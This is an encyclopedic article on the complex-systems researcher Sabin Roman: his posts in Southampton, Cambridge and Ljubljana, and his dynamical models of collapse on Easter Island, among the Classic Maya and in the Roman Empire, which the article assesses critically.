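# Sabin Roman: career and research on societal collapse, from Southampton to Cambridge and Ljubljana

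## Education, posts and collaborators

Sabin Roman is a complex-systems researcher who builds small mathematical models of how societies grow and collapse. Roman works in the Department of Knowledge Technologies at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a large research institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Roman previously studied mathematical physics in Edinburgh, completed a doctorate at the University of Southampton and held a research post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Roman has modelled historical cases including Easter Island, the Classic Maya, the Roman Empire and the Chinese dynasties, and more recently has applied similar mathematics to booms and busts in technology, including AI. A recurring idea in this work is that a society or market can pass from stability to violent swings when a single rate, such as the speed at which people harvest a resource, crosses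 a threshold.

### Edinburgh and Southampton

Roman's staff profile at CSER lists a background in mathematical physics and a master's degree from the University of Edinburgh, but gives no year for the degree. Roman's doctorate at Southampton was in Complex Systems Simulation, which uses computer models to study systems with many interacting parts. Roman had started it by August 2014, when he took a poster to a student conference in Brighton. The poster extended HANDY, a model of population and nature, from one society to several. Eight more meetings followed, the last in Cancún in September 2017. Roman signed the thesis declaration on 8 January 2018.

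Roman's thesis, *Dynamic and game theoretic modelling of societal growth, structure and collapse* (2018), consists of three journal articles with an introduction and a conclusion. In the acknowledgements, Roman thanked two supervisors, Markus Brede and Seth Bullock, and the Institute for Complex Systems Simulation, which had housed the project. Roman wrote the first article, on Easter Island (2017), with Bullock and Brede; the second, on the Maya (2018), with Brede and Erika Palmer of the University of Bergen; and the third (2017) with Brede alone. The third article uses game theory on networks to study how social inequality arises and does not address collapse.

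### The Cambridge post

CSER is a research centre of the University of Cambridge. The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price started it in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. On its *About us* page, CSER says it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Its staff work on biological, environmental and AI risks, and on how to manage extreme technological risk in general. CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since the institute launched in 2023.

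An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The collapses that Roman models were regional and humanity carried on elsewhere, so none of them was existential. A centre for existential risk studies them in the hope that they have something in common with what could happen to a global society. Roman had already made that case in the thesis, which uses past societies as test cases because each occupied a limited area for a limited time, making the relation between people and environment easier to measure. CSER's profile makes a much stronger claim, crediting Roman with finding patterns in the historical cases "that generalise to modern society". Whether they do depends on how sound the individual models are.

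It is uncertain when Roman started the post. CSER used to name its new postdoctoral researchers in periodic reports to its management board, but Roman is not among the recruits in the report published in late 2018, the one covering November 2018 to April 2019 (CSER, 2019) or the one written in February 2020 (CSER, 2020). However, the February 2020 report lists Roman's model of the army, territory and coinage of the Western Empire among the centre's recent papers, so Roman probably had a link with the centre by early 2020. None of the three reports covers recruitment between the spring and autumn of 2019, so Roman may have arrived then, but this is a guess.

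Roman was a Research Associate at CSER by 27 October 2020, when the centre's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) introduced him as working on feedback between demographic, environmental, economic and technological factors. *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (Roman and Bertolotti, December 2022) still lists CSER first under Roman's name, followed by the Odyssean Institute, a non-profit concerned with global risk. It acknowledges funding from the Grantham Foundation, an environmental funder.

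Since completing his doctorate, Roman has collaborated mainly with Francesco Bertolotti of LIUC Carlo Cattaneo University, near Milan. They published together in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026, on subjects ranging from the scheduling of American film releases to the emergence of chaos in global history. According to the 2026 paper, Roman conceived the study, ran the project and wrote the first draft, Bertolotti handled data and validation, and both worked on the method and the software.

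### The move to Ljubljana

On 8 October 2024 Roman, from the Jožef Stefan Institute, gave a fifteen-minute talk in Vipava, in western Slovenia, at the first workshop of SMASH (Machine Learning for Sciences and Humanities). The European Union and the Slovenian government jointly fund this fellowship programme, which gives 50 postdoctoral researchers from around the world two years each at one of five Slovenian institutions (SMASH, 2024). In the same press release, SMASH announced 18 fellows from its second call but did not name them, so it is unclear from the release which call brought Roman to Slovenia.

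The programme began on 1 July 2023, according to the University of Ljubljana's *SMASH* project page, so Roman's fellowship cannot have started earlier. The Cambridge post probably ended between December 2022, the date of the power-law paper, and the talk in October 2024. If the fellowship had begun by the time of that talk, an uninterrupted two-year term would have ended by October 2026, and Roman's current position may have other funding.

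The Department of Knowledge Technologies develops AI methods, including machine learning, language technology and what the Jožef Stefan Institute calls computational scientific discovery. This work suits a modeller who, according to CSER, now concentrates on machine-learning tools for complex systems. Roman's exact job title is unclear. The undated profile *Sabin Roman*, on the researcher network Loop, gives "Senior Researcher" at the institute as its main entry and a postdoctoral post in the institute's Department of Biotechnology as a second. The second entry fits poorly with the other sources. SMASH's *Jožef Stefan Institute* lists Knowledge Technologies and two physics departments as participants, but not Biotechnology, and Roman's own paper of February 2026 also gives Knowledge Technologies. "Senior Researcher" may well be right, but no dated source confirms it.

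*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) lists two more affiliations for Roman: CSER and Bertolotti's laboratory at LIUC. CSER describes Roman's work there in the past tense, but people who leave the centre can keep a formal tie to it. In its late-2018 report, CSER listed the philosopher Adrian Currie as a new research affiliate just after Currie had left for a lectureship in Exeter. Roman may have a similar arrangement. The CSER affiliation is good evidence of a continuing connection with Cambridge, but no evidence of a salaried post there.

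In the 2026 paper, Roman and Bertolotti thanked SMASH and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that has long funded work on risks from AI. In May 2026 Roman won the best poster prize at a conference on integrated assessment models, which combine climate, economy and environment in one calculation. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Member of our department recieved Best Poster Award* (2026) gives the poster's title as "Modelling the collapse of complex societies", which was also the title of the talk in Vipava.

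### Collapse, steady states and cycles

"Collapse" can refer to anything from a market crash to human extinction. Archaeologists usually cite the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who in 1988 defined societal collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here includes specialised occupations, institutions and layers of government. Drawing on Tainter, Roman listed in the thesis what tends to disappear: economic functions, central control, trade, and investment in art and architecture. Many people often die as well, but the definition does not require it.

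Tainter doubted that equations were useful for studying collapse, arguing that they cannot capture the full scope of a society's complexity or what drives it. Roman answered with an argument from Peter Turchin, a leading advocate of mathematical history, that verbal reasoning works well enough when causes simply add up but tends to mislead once a system has time lags and feedback that is out of proportion to its cause. Roman was also wary of very large simulations, such as the World3 model behind *The Limits to Growth*, because nobody can separate and check so many poorly understood processes at once. The thesis aims for mid-sized models, with enough detail to reproduce the archaeological record and few enough equations to analyse on paper. Roman argued that if a simple model can reproduce the record, historians' more elaborate accounts are at least open to question. This seems fair, though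 the challenge is limited because several different simple models may fit the same sparse record.

The models are dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how quantities such as population and resources change each other over time. One equation might give how fast the population grows with a given supply of food, and another how fast the forest shrinks with a given number of people cutting it. A computer starts from chosen values, calculates the changes over a short interval, updates the quantities and repeats. Numbers called parameters stay fixed throughout a run. The most important parameter in Roman's models of societies is the extraction rate, α, which is how fast a society harvests its resources.

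Such a system may settle at a steady state, where all the quantities stop changing. Births then balance deaths, and regrowth balances the harvest. The steady state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The system may instead settle into a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation to which it returns after small disturbances. A Hopf bifurcation is the point at which raising a parameter turns a stable steady state into an oscillation.

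A shower with slow pipes is a good example. Suppose the water takes ten seconds to get from the tap to the bather, who turns the tap towards hot when the water feels too cold and back again when it feels too hot. If the bather is patient and makes small corrections, the temperature settles. An impatient bather keeps turning the tap during the ten seconds before the water changes, gets scalded, then turns it back too far and freezes. Comfortable water is still a steady state for the impatient bather, because nobody would touch the tap if the temperature were exactly right. But it is no longer stable, because the slightest error grows into a swing between too hot and too cold.

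In the simplest mathematical model of the shower, the bather changes the temperature at the tap by *k* degrees per second for every degree of error, and the delay is τ seconds. The water temperature settles if *k* × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and swings ever more widely if it is more. With a ten-second delay, the limit for *k* is roughly 0.16. A real tap only turns so far, so the swings eventually stop growing.

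Mathematicians call a Hopf bifurcation "supercritical" when the new oscillation is stable. The swings are tiny just past the threshold, and at first their size grows with the square root of the distance beyond it. They therefore grow fastest near the threshold, and going four times as far past it doubles their size. In a society, the lag arises because the quantities involved change slowly. A population that grew when resources were plentiful is still large when they run short. Faster harvesting can make the overshoot larger.

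In the Vipava talk *Modelling the collapse of complex societies*, Roman (2024) interpreted a stable steady state as a sustainable society and a large limit cycle as an unsustainable one. This interpretation is open to question, because a society in a limit cycle recovers after every fall, indefinitely, whereas many historical societies never recovered. The model also tracks population, resources and wealth, while Tainter defines collapse in terms of institutions, so a fall in these variables counts as a collapse in Tainter's sense only if the institutions fall too.

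## Collapse as a threshold: the doctoral models

The two collapse models in the thesis have three and five equations. Roman settled on this size after reviewing earlier models that were too large or too small. Hosler and colleagues' 1977 model of the Maya had 40 variables and produced an average lifespan of 13 years and a population of 10⁻³⁶ people after the year 800. A later simulation of individual Anasazi households in Arizona matched the archaeological record well, but Janssen showed in 2009 that most of the match came from the modellers' own input estimates of how many people the land could feed. At the other extreme, Hamblin and Pitcher tried to explain the Maya collapse with single equations in 1980, and a critic pointed out that the same equation could support opposite explanations.

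### Easter Island

The 2017 paper by Roman, Bullock and Brede follows three quantities over time: the population (x), renewable resources such as trees and crops (y), and wealth (z), meaning food stores, tools and shelter. The first equation gives the change in population per year:

dx/dt = (b − d·e^(−z/(ρx)))·x

When wealth per person is high, the exponential term vanishes and the population grows at its maximum rate, b, which is 0.2% a year. When there is no wealth, it shrinks by d − b, or 1% a year. The parameter ρ, whose value corresponds to 25 years of a person's basic needs, sets how much wealth counts as high.

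dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K) − α·x·y

Resources regrow at a rate r of up to 0.4% a year, slowing as they approach a ceiling K of 12,000 units. Each person harvests one millionth of the remaining stock per year (the extraction rate, α).

dz/dt = α·x·y − s·x·(1 − e^(−z/(ρx))) − c·z

Everything people harvest becomes wealth. Each person consumes up to s = 0.004 units of wealth a year, and less when it is scarce. Wealth also decays at a rate c, which is zero in the Easter Island runs.

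While resources are plentiful, each person harvests three times what they need and stores the surplus. The population can therefore keep growing long after the harvest per person has started to fall. When the stores run out, there are too many people for the remaining resources, which regrow slowly. Storage delays the effects of scarcity, much as the slow pipes in the shower delay a change in temperature.

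Setting all three rates of change to zero gives a steady state of about 2,900 people and 3,300 units of resources. Whether a society can stay there depends on α. Roman and colleagues measured α against the lowest rate at which anyone could live on the island:

| Extraction rate, as a multiple of the minimum | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | People cannot harvest enough to live on and die out |
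| 1 to 2.8 | Population, resources and wealth settle at a steady state |
| 2.8 to about 10 | Repeated boom and bust |
| Above about 10 | People exhaust the resources and die out, and the resources recover |

The boundary at 2.8 is a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, and Roman and colleagues derived an exact formula for it. With their parameter values, Easter Island is at 3.6, so cutting the extraction rate by 22% would have brought it down to the threshold. Faster regrowth raises the threshold. A higher ceiling on resources, K, lowers it because the minimum rate is inversely proportional to K, so a richer island is more likely to collapse at the same extraction rate per person.

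Roman and colleagues compared their model with a well-known 1998 model by the economists Brander and Taylor, which tracks only population and resources. In the 1998 model, population growth depends directly on the current harvest, so it responds to scarcity without delay. The population peaks centuries too early and then declines gently. With mostly the same parameter values, Roman and colleagues' model produced a peak of about 10,000 people around 1600 and a steep fall, as in the reconstruction published by Flenley and Bahn in 2003. They judged the match by eye, and the reconstruction combines data with estimates.

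### A neighbour that harvests less

In the paper, subtitled "A hypothetical look at Easter Island", Roman and colleagues mainly asked whether a neighbouring island would have helped. They added a second society and joined the two by diffusive coupling, a link through which people, goods or resources flow from where there is more to where there is less. Each year, 10% of the difference in population moves across, along with 10% of the difference in wealth and 1% of the difference in resources. If one island had 10,000 people and the other 5,000, about 500 people a year would move from the first to the second.

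In the main example, the neighbour harvests at 1.8 times the minimum, half Easter Island's rate. Easter Island goes through boom and bust when the two are not linked, while the neighbour settles. Linking them makes both settle, whether only people move, people and resources move, or all three do.

According to the thesis abstract, collapse can be prevented in both societies if at least one harvests below the threshold. The detailed results are more restrictive. When only people move, or when everything moves, both societies stabilise if their extraction rates average less than roughly three times the minimum. In the main example, the average is 2.7 times the minimum. The pair behaves much like a single society harvesting at the average rate, so a frugal society can make up for only moderate overharvesting by its neighbour. The stable region is larger when people and resources move but goods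 do not. If both societies harvest above the threshold, they collapse together.

"Prevented" also refers to the very long run. The simulations cover 50,000 years, and in two of the three versions the islands oscillate for a long time before settling, so people could live through several crashes first.

Roman and colleagues also tried a version in which people move only towards the richer society. This stabilises more combinations of extraction rates, but sometimes one of the two societies disappears. In the main example, if resources can move as well, everyone on the frugal island eventually moves to Easter Island. This outcome is still classed as sustainable in the model.

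### Did the population collapse?

It is now doubtful that Easter Island (Rapa Nui) had a population collapse before Europeans arrived in 1722. The strongest evidence against one is genetic. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people probably lived before the slave raids and smallpox of the 1860s, which reduced the population to about 110.

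A person's genome carries traces of how large the ancestral population was at different times. In these 15 genomes, the low point came about 28 generations earlier, not long before people settled the island, and the population then grew steadily. The team also simulated crashes in the 1600s, and those that left half the population or less did not fit the genetic data. European visitors estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there. A fall to that level from 10,000 would have left 15% to 30% of the population, well inside the excluded range. A second genetic measure ruled out only crashes that left a fifth or less, so the case against a milder decline is weaker. The method estimates effective population size, which reflects genetic diversity and is not a headcount, so it shows how the population rose and fell better than how many people there were.

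*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people the island's food could have supported. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in gardens covered or mixed with rocks, which kept the soil moist and added nutrients. Using infrared satellite images and machine learning, Davis and colleagues found 0.76 km² of these gardens, compared with earlier estimates of 4.9 to 21.1 km². They calculated that the gardens could have fed about 2,000 people on average and 3,901 at most. Adding fish and other crops raised the average by half, to about 3,000, which agrees with early European accounts.

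However, this calculation seems to contain a mistake. An area of 0.76 km² is 76 hectares, but the population estimates use 760. Gardens covering 76 hectares would have fed at most about 390 people. Either the islanders got most of their food elsewhere, or the survey missed most of the gardens, some of which modern building and farming have destroyed. The study still casts doubt on the older, much larger garden estimates, but its agreement with the figure of 3,000 is weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

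Researchers also disagree about the radiocarbon evidence. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) fits a simple model, driven by climate and palm cover, to the number of dated remains over time and finds several declines before European contact. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) attributes the dips in such data to sampling error and date calibration, and finds no collapse. On balance, a crash on the scale Roman modelled looks unlikely, mainly because of the genomic evidence.

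The dates are a further problem. Roman's simulation starts in the year 400 with 1,100 people, but Moreno-Mayar and colleagues put the settlement of the island at about 1250. The equations contain no calendar dates, so starting the same run in 1250 moves everything 850 years later. The peak would then come around 2450. In 1722 the island would have had a growing population of at most 2,800, which is close to what the Europeans reported. But it would still have had well over half of its resources, whereas the real island had lost its forest.

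The absence of a crash therefore does not show which side of the threshold the islanders were on. They may have been harvesting sustainably, or they may have been harvesting too fast but not for long enough to cause a crash. The mathematics of the threshold is unaffected, as is the coupling result, which was always a thought experiment. But the historical match has lost its support. Roman and colleagues had offered it as partial validation of the model and as a reason to think its parameter values realistic, though they said that explaining the real collapse, including the roles of rats and European contact, was beyond the paper's scope. In the thesis abstract, Roman goes further and suggests a "universal mechanism" of collapse, for which Easter Island is now poor evidence.

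### The Classic Maya

The basic facts are firmer in the Maya case, since nobody doubts that the Maya abandoned many lowland cities from the ninth century onwards. Roman, Palmer and Brede (2018) modelled a typical region of 1,000 km² with five equations: three for groups of people, one for the land's capacity to produce food and one for monuments.

Swidden farmers clear a plot, harvest it and leave it to recover for about 20 years. Intensive farmers harvest every year and produce 20 times as much per person, but can use a plot only about seven times in a row before it fails. Builders put up monuments. Swidden farmers become builders when food is abundant, and builders return to farming when it is scarce. The amount of food per person, n, links the equations:

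n = w × (swidden farmers + 20 × intensive farmers) ÷ total population × (1 − e^(−y/(0.2wK)))

Here w is rainfall relative to normal, y is the land's current capacity and K is its maximum. The last factor stays close to 1 while the land is in good condition and drops sharply once capacity falls below about a fifth of the maximum. Births exceed deaths when n is above 1.

At first, 90% of people are swidden farmers, 10% are intensive farmers and no newcomers take up intensive farming. In the year 550, the modellers raise the share of each new generation that farms intensively from zero to 73%. Food becomes plentiful, the population climbs towards 100,000 and monument building increases rapidly. The land then wears out, and the population falls steeply around 900. The modellers chose both 550 and 73% by searching for the values that best matched the historical record. The remaining mismatch,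 measured as the area between the modelled and historical curves divided by the area under the historical curve, was about 10% for population and 15% for monuments.

Roman and colleagues compared four runs of the model. Without the farming shift, the population rises only modestly. With the shift, it follows nearly the same path whether rainfall from the year 800 onward is normal, 50% higher or 50% lower, because by then farming has already exhausted much of the land. They concluded that earlier researchers may have overestimated the role of drought.

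None of the four runs combines drought with the old way of farming, so the comparison shows that the model can produce a collapse without drought, but it doesn't rule out drought as a cause. Kuil and colleagues, in a 2016 model built around water, found that a modest drop in rainfall could have cut the population by 80%. The need for a farming shift is also partly built into the model. If everyone is a swidden farmer, n cannot exceed 1 in normal rainfall, so the population cannot grow. The date of the shift is more impressive, because the search could have picked any year from 350 to 750 and the one it found is about when archaeologists start the Late Classic period, the height of Maya expansion.

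Turner and Sabloff (2012), in *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands*, proposed more causes than Roman's model includes. In their view, the Maya had put heavy stress on the land and a drying climate made it worse, while trade moved from land routes to the sea. Conflict grew, the elite lost control and people decided to leave. Overuse of the land is central to both accounts, but the region in Roman's model has no migration, so its population can fall only when deaths exceed births. If many people moved away, the model could match the population curve for the wrong reason.

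### What a good fit proves

To check for overfitting, Roman and colleagues varied nearly all of the Maya model's parameters and found that the fit worsened gradually as they moved away from the best values. An earlier Maya model had been so sensitive that a slightly smaller army would have averted the collapse. The sensitivity analysis is good evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of parameter values, though it cannot show whether a different set of equations would fit just as well.

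The historical record only loosely constrains the Maya model. Its parameter table has 19 entries, and the modellers tuned nine of them at least partly to improve the fit. They compared the model with three historical curves, for growth rates, population and monument building, but they had calculated the population curve from the growth rates. Only two curves were therefore independent, and both were reconstructions. Roman also found that the model could still match the record with intensive farming anywhere from 2 to 20 times as productive as swidden, provided that the starting population and the amount of land were rescaled. The fit is therefore weak evidence of how productive Maya farming was.

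Easter Island research has the same problem. In 2015, Brandt and Merico built a larger model that included rats and disease, tried several explanations of the collapse and got plausible results from all of them. Roman blamed this on the number of uncertain parameters. Using fewer equations helps, but it does not make up for missing data. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* compares just four simple hypotheses and still cannot confidently tell them apart, possibly because there are so few radiocarbon dates.

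A harder test would be to predict data that were not used to fit the models. Roman could, for example, have fitted the Maya model to population alone and then checked its predictions for monuments, or fitted it to one city and tried it on another. The thesis proposes modelling a network of Maya sites, each with its own parameters, partly because this would allow more validation. Until someone runs such a test, the models are best read as showing that overuse of resources *could* have been enough to cause a collapse. This is still useful against the claim that only drought or invasion could explain one.

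In 2004, Tainter doubted that equations were useful for studying collapse. He responded to the Maya paper in a 2018 comment in *Nature Sustainability*, "Modelling the mysterious Maya". Roman quotes one line of it in his slides for the Vipava talk: "We need more model building of this calibre." Given Tainter's earlier doubts, this is a real compliment, but it concerns the quality of the modelling and does not commit him to the paper's explanation of the collapse.

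### Rationality on networks

The thesis's third paper, by Roman and Brede, is about inequality. It models a network of 1,000 players with 2,000 links between them. Linked players play simple games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and those with more links make fewer mistakes. A computer repeatedly moves a link at random and keeps the change if it brings play closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

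In the Prisoner's Dilemma this produced a core of 13 players, all linked to one another, and a large periphery of players with very few links. It did so because a link to the core includes at least one nearly perfect player, while a link between two poorly connected players joins two error-prone ones. The core and periphery came much closer to the equilibrium than the "scale-free" network that earlier researchers had claimed was best, which has a few large hubs and many players of intermediate size. Roman and Brede suggested a parallel with the concentration of wealth and corporate control. The parallel is loose, because they assumed from the start that connections make people more rational, and a concentrated network follows fairly directly from that assumption.

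## A general feedback pattern behind historical collapses

The Easter Island and Maya models describe farming societies that overuse their land. Roman wanted a theory that would also cover empires and built it on Joseph Tainter's explanation of collapse, which does not depend on any one resource.

### Diminishing returns

Tainter argued in 1988 that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, which take food and energy to maintain, and later additions help less than the first ones. In *Theories and Models*, a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Roman (2023) traces this idea to the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that working a field more intensively raises the harvest but lowers the yield per hour of work. Tainter found the same pattern well beyond farming. In 1958, for example, the United States needed twice as many scientists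 and engineers as in 1946, and three times the investment, to produce the same number of patent applications.

Societies tend to add to old solutions instead of replacing them, so they have more and more to maintain. Eventually most of a society's energy goes into upkeep, and little is left for responding to droughts or invasions. A shock that it would once have survived can then cause it to collapse.

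Roman uses this pattern to criticise single-cause explanations. The Roman Empire had faced barbarian attacks for centuries, the Minoans had lived through earlier earthquakes, and class conflict exists in every society, so none of these alone can explain why a society collapsed when it did. This is a good argument against blaming the last shock before a collapse, but it is weaker if that shock was much larger than the earlier ones.

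Roman turned Tainter's theory into a loop of three quantities. Complexity lets a society exploit more resources, the resources bring returns, and the returns support more complexity. Complexity also has costs, which reduce the returns. According to *Modelling the long-term evolution and collapse of societies*, a conference supplement on this work, complexity's positive effect on returns dominates while a society grows, and its negative effect dominates while the society declines.

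On Easter Island, complexity means the farming population, resources are land, trees and fish, and returns are food, tools and shelter. In the Western Roman Empire, complexity means the army, resources are territory, and returns are taxes and precious metals. The parallel is imperfect because the islanders used up their resources by harvesting them, whereas the army added to the empire's territory.

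Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, tested Tainter's reasoning independently with a simulated network of 400 labourers. Whenever energy per head falls below what the society needs, one well-connected labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing but make the labourers linked to them more productive. The first few appointments raise output because they reach many labourers. Later ones reach hardly anyone new, so output falls and another administrator is appointed, until no labourers are left and production stops.

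In this basic version, administrators never go back to labouring. When Schunck and colleagues let about one member of the society change roles at random in each time step, the society could last longer. Total collapse therefore depends on both diminishing returns and the assumption that a society cannot simplify itself.

### The Western Roman Empire

In 1984 the historian Alexander Demandt compiled a list of 210 reasons that people had given for the fall of the Roman Empire. Roman and Palmer (2019), in *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, instead linked three quantities between 500 BCE and 500 CE: the size of the army, the area of the territory and the share of silver in the coins (s). Before the empire's division in 395, their equations for the change per year are:

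d(army)/dt = 1,142 × (s/0.5 − 1)

d(territory)/dt = 14,276 × (s/0.5 − 1) + 326 × (army/200,000 − 1)

ds/dt = 0.002856 × (1 − territory/2,500,000)

If the coins are pure silver, the army gains 1,142 soldiers a year and the territory grows by roughly 14,000 km². If they are less than half silver, the army shrinks, and the territory soon does too. The silver content rises when the territory is smaller than 2.5 million km² and falls when it is larger. It serves as a measure of the returns on conquest, on the reasoning that early conquests brought in plunder while later ones cost more than they yielded.

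Together the equations produce a single wave with a period of 1,100 years. The coins are purest around 100 BCE. The army and territory peak around 175 CE, at about 400,000 soldiers and 5 million km², by which time the coins are only half silver.

The curves match the record well, but the match cannot show that good coinage made the army grow. Roman and Palmer had hoped to use software that finds equations from data, but the data were too coarse. They instead approximated the data with sine and cosine curves and worked out which equations have those curves as solutions, so the equations had to fit if the curves did. Any two quantities that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart satisfy equations of this kind. The record also covers less than one full cycle.

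Roman and Palmer's check on the figure of 2.5 million km² has a similar problem. It is not very demanding, because two different travel speeds can pass it. The check uses a theory by Cesare Marchetti and Jesse Ausubel, which holds that a state is stable if its borders are within 14 days' travel of its centre. For a circular territory of 2.5 million km², this means travelling 63 km a day, close to the 67 km of the imperial post. But Roman and Palmer also used a second formula, which gives 112 km a day, and matched that to the top speed of river travel, 120 km a day.

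The model has a steady state at 200,000 soldiers, 2.5 million km² and half-silver coins. It is "neutrally stable", like a pendulum without friction, which keeps swinging as widely as it started. Roman and Palmer's "optimal policy" moves the empire to this steady state in 171, during the reign of Marcus Aurelius. The empire gives up about half its army and half its territory and fixes the silver content of its coins at 50%. All three quantities then stay constant. In a second run, they end up 20% above the steady state and oscillate gently.

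Roman and Palmer suggest that such a policy could have prolonged the empire by several centuries, though they call it a thought experiment and admit it might not have worked. The main difficulty is that the model doesn't include enemies. According to History & Policy (2006), an outside shock caused the third-century debasement. From the 230s the Sasanian dynasty turned Iraq and Iran into a rival superpower and defeated three emperors, and Rome had to pay a rapidly growing army from a limited stock of silver. In this account the army grew as the coins got worse, whereas in the model bad coins make it shrink. If the empire had halved its army in 171, it would have had about 200,000 soldiers to face the Sasanians.

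Other evidence does not fit a single long wave either. History News Network reports that farming in most of the empire was most active in the fourth century, just before the collapse in the west. Baker (2011), in *The Roman Dominate from the Perspective of Demographic-Structural Theory*, found that the Western Empire seems to have expanded until about 350 before declining again. In Roman and Palmer's model, the Western Empire declines from the second century onward.

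The Western Empire also differs from the doctoral models in having no threshold. Roman and Palmer describe it as on an unsustainable path from the beginning. Their remedy is to change the size of the army and territory, while Easter Island needed a lower extraction rate. The cases share the loop between complexity, resources and returns.

In 2021 Roman published the paper "Historical dynamics of the Chinese dynasties". China is a useful case because unified rule broke down and returned several times, whereas the Western Roman Empire fell only once. The idea that Chinese dynasties suffered from diminishing returns is older than Tainter's theory. Roman and Palmer credit a similar argument to Owen Lattimore's 1940 book on China's Inner Asian frontiers.

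### Networks of societies

Roman and Bertolotti (2023), in *Global history, the emergence of chaos and inducing sustainability in networks*, reduced the loop to three equations that do not represent any particular society. Apart from a small correction that keeps the calculation stable near zero, they are:

dx/dt = b·z/x − d·x

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K) − α·x²·y

dz/dt = α·x²·y − c·z

Here x is the population (or, more generally, a society's capacity to extract resources), y is the resources and z is the returns. Capacity grows with the returns per unit of capacity (at rate b) and decays at rate d. The symbols r, K and c mean the same as in the Easter Island model. The harvest depends on x² because people cooperate, so doubling the population quadruples the harvest from the same stock, rather than doubling it as in the Easter Island model.

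The steady state gives way to a limit cycle at a critical extraction rate:

α_c = [2cd + (c + 2d)²]/(4Kb) × (1 + √(1 + 8rcd(c + 2d)/[2cd + (c + 2d)²]²))

With the paper's typical values (b = 2, K = 100, and c, d and r all 0.05), the first factor is 0.0000344 and the second is 2.09, so α_c is about 0.000072. The society dies out if α is below 0.0000125, and its steady population is largest when α is 0.000025. It can harvest at almost three times that rate before the swings begin, but its steady population falls by about a quarter as harvesting increases, from 31.6 units to 24.0. This resembles Tainter's theory, in that the society works harder but supports a smaller population.

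Roman and Bertolotti then linked several societies. In one version, each region's harvest depends on the populations of all the regions. If all the populations count equally, the regions move in step and behave like one society. When Roman and Bertolotti made each region's own population count 1% more than the others and raised α above three times the critical rate, the regions still moved in step, but irregularly. Two runs whose starting values differed by a billionth eventually diverged.

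They estimated the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two such runs drift apart, at 0.0034 per year. Its inverse, about 290 years, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. Roman gives these figures as 0.0036 and 280 years in the Vipava slides.

This chaos is puzzling because Roman and Bertolotti report a regular cycle for a single society. If three regions move exactly in step, their populations are equal, and the network equations become those of a single society with an extraction rate 0.3% higher. Perhaps a single society is also chaotic at some high extraction rates, or the regions are slightly out of step, or small numerical errors cause the irregularity. It is hard to accept their claim that chaos is a generic feature of the system until someone finds out which explanation is right.

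The second kind of network does not have this problem. Each region harvests alone, and people migrate from more populated regions to less populated ones by diffusive coupling. Some regions are frugal, with α at 0.000025, and the rest harvest at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times the critical rate. Roman and Bertolotti arranged them in a chain, a ring and a star. At 1.5 times the critical rate, the whole network could reach a steady state if migration was within the right range. At the higher rates, large swings generally remained.

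In a random network where each region had four neighbours on average, 20% of the regions being frugal could be enough, if they were not next to each other. The average extraction rate in such a network was at least 1.27 times the critical rate. This result is stronger than the one for Easter Island, where the average mostly had to be below the critical rate, but it holds only for some migration rates and fairly moderate overharvesting.

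### The Θ-process

Roman later named the general pattern the Θ-process (theta process). The International Big History Association (2025), which hosted a webinar by Roman on the subject, describes it as a pattern of feedback loops linking a society's complexity, its exploitation of resources and the returns it generates. The loops operate over centuries and are meant to explain both growth and decline. A different activity or institution drives them in each type of society:

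| Driving activity or institution | Societies |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Easter Island, the lowland Classic Maya |
| Military and state bureaucracy | The Western Roman Empire, Imperial China |
| Religious beliefs | The Egyptian Old Kingdom, the Greenland Norse |
| Trade | The eastern Mediterranean in the Bronze Age |

Roman singles out this pattern using an argument about time scales. The Vipava slides give an open-ended list of factors that might matter in a collapse, from inequality to the ruler's character. If a theory is a ranking of these factors by importance, 14 factors allow 14! possible theories, or about 87 billion. Roman narrows them down by analogy with astronomy, looking for a social force that dominates over long periods as gravity does over the distances between planets.

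The slides give timescales of 100,000 years for biological evolution, 10,000 for the emergence of farming and hierarchy, 1,000 for the complexity loop, 100 for dynastic policies and 10 for economic cycles. On a later poster, Roman changed the timescale of the complexity loop to between 300 and 1,000 years. To explain a rise and fall lasting centuries, one can then treat the slower processes as fixed and assume that the faster ones average out. Similarly, one can explain why summer is warmer than winter without including slow changes such as ice ages or fast ones such as daily cloud cover.

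This is a sensible way to start, but it does not single out the complexity loop, because Roman puts religion on the same time scale and the poster adds technology. The argument also conflicts with the chaotic version of the network model. In a chaotic system, small disturbances grow instead of averaging out, so a short war or a bad ruler could change the course of the following centuries.

### Could the theory fail?

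*Mapping out collapse research* describes Tainter's theory of collapse as the most compact because it applies to every society without adaptation. This is convenient, but it may also make the theory impossible to disprove. The Θ-process is even more flexible, because Roman can choose the driving institution, the resource and the measure of returns separately for each society, knowing the outcome. All seven cases in the table also involve a decline or collapse.

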